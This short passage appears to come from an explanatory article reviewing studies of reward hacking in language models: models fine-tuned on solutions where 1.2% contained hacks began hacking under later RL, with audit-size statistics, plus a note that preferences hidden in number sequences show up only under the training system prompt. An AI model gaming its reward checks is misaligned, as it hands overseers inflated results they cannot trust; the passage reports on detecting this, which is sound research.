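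Rare problems are harder to find. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers fine-tuned six models on solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacks. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of later RL, and their true performance collapsed. A random audit of 50 solutions from such a dataset would miss every hack 55% of the time, and an auditor would need to check about 250 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Filtering the solutions by true instead of measured reward removed the problem, but this requires a better check than the one used in training.

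Developers can't find a preference hidden in number sequences by reading the data, so they have to test the trained model on questions unrelated to the training task, using the same system prompt as in training. In Nief's experiments, a test under a different prompt would usually have missed most of the effect.
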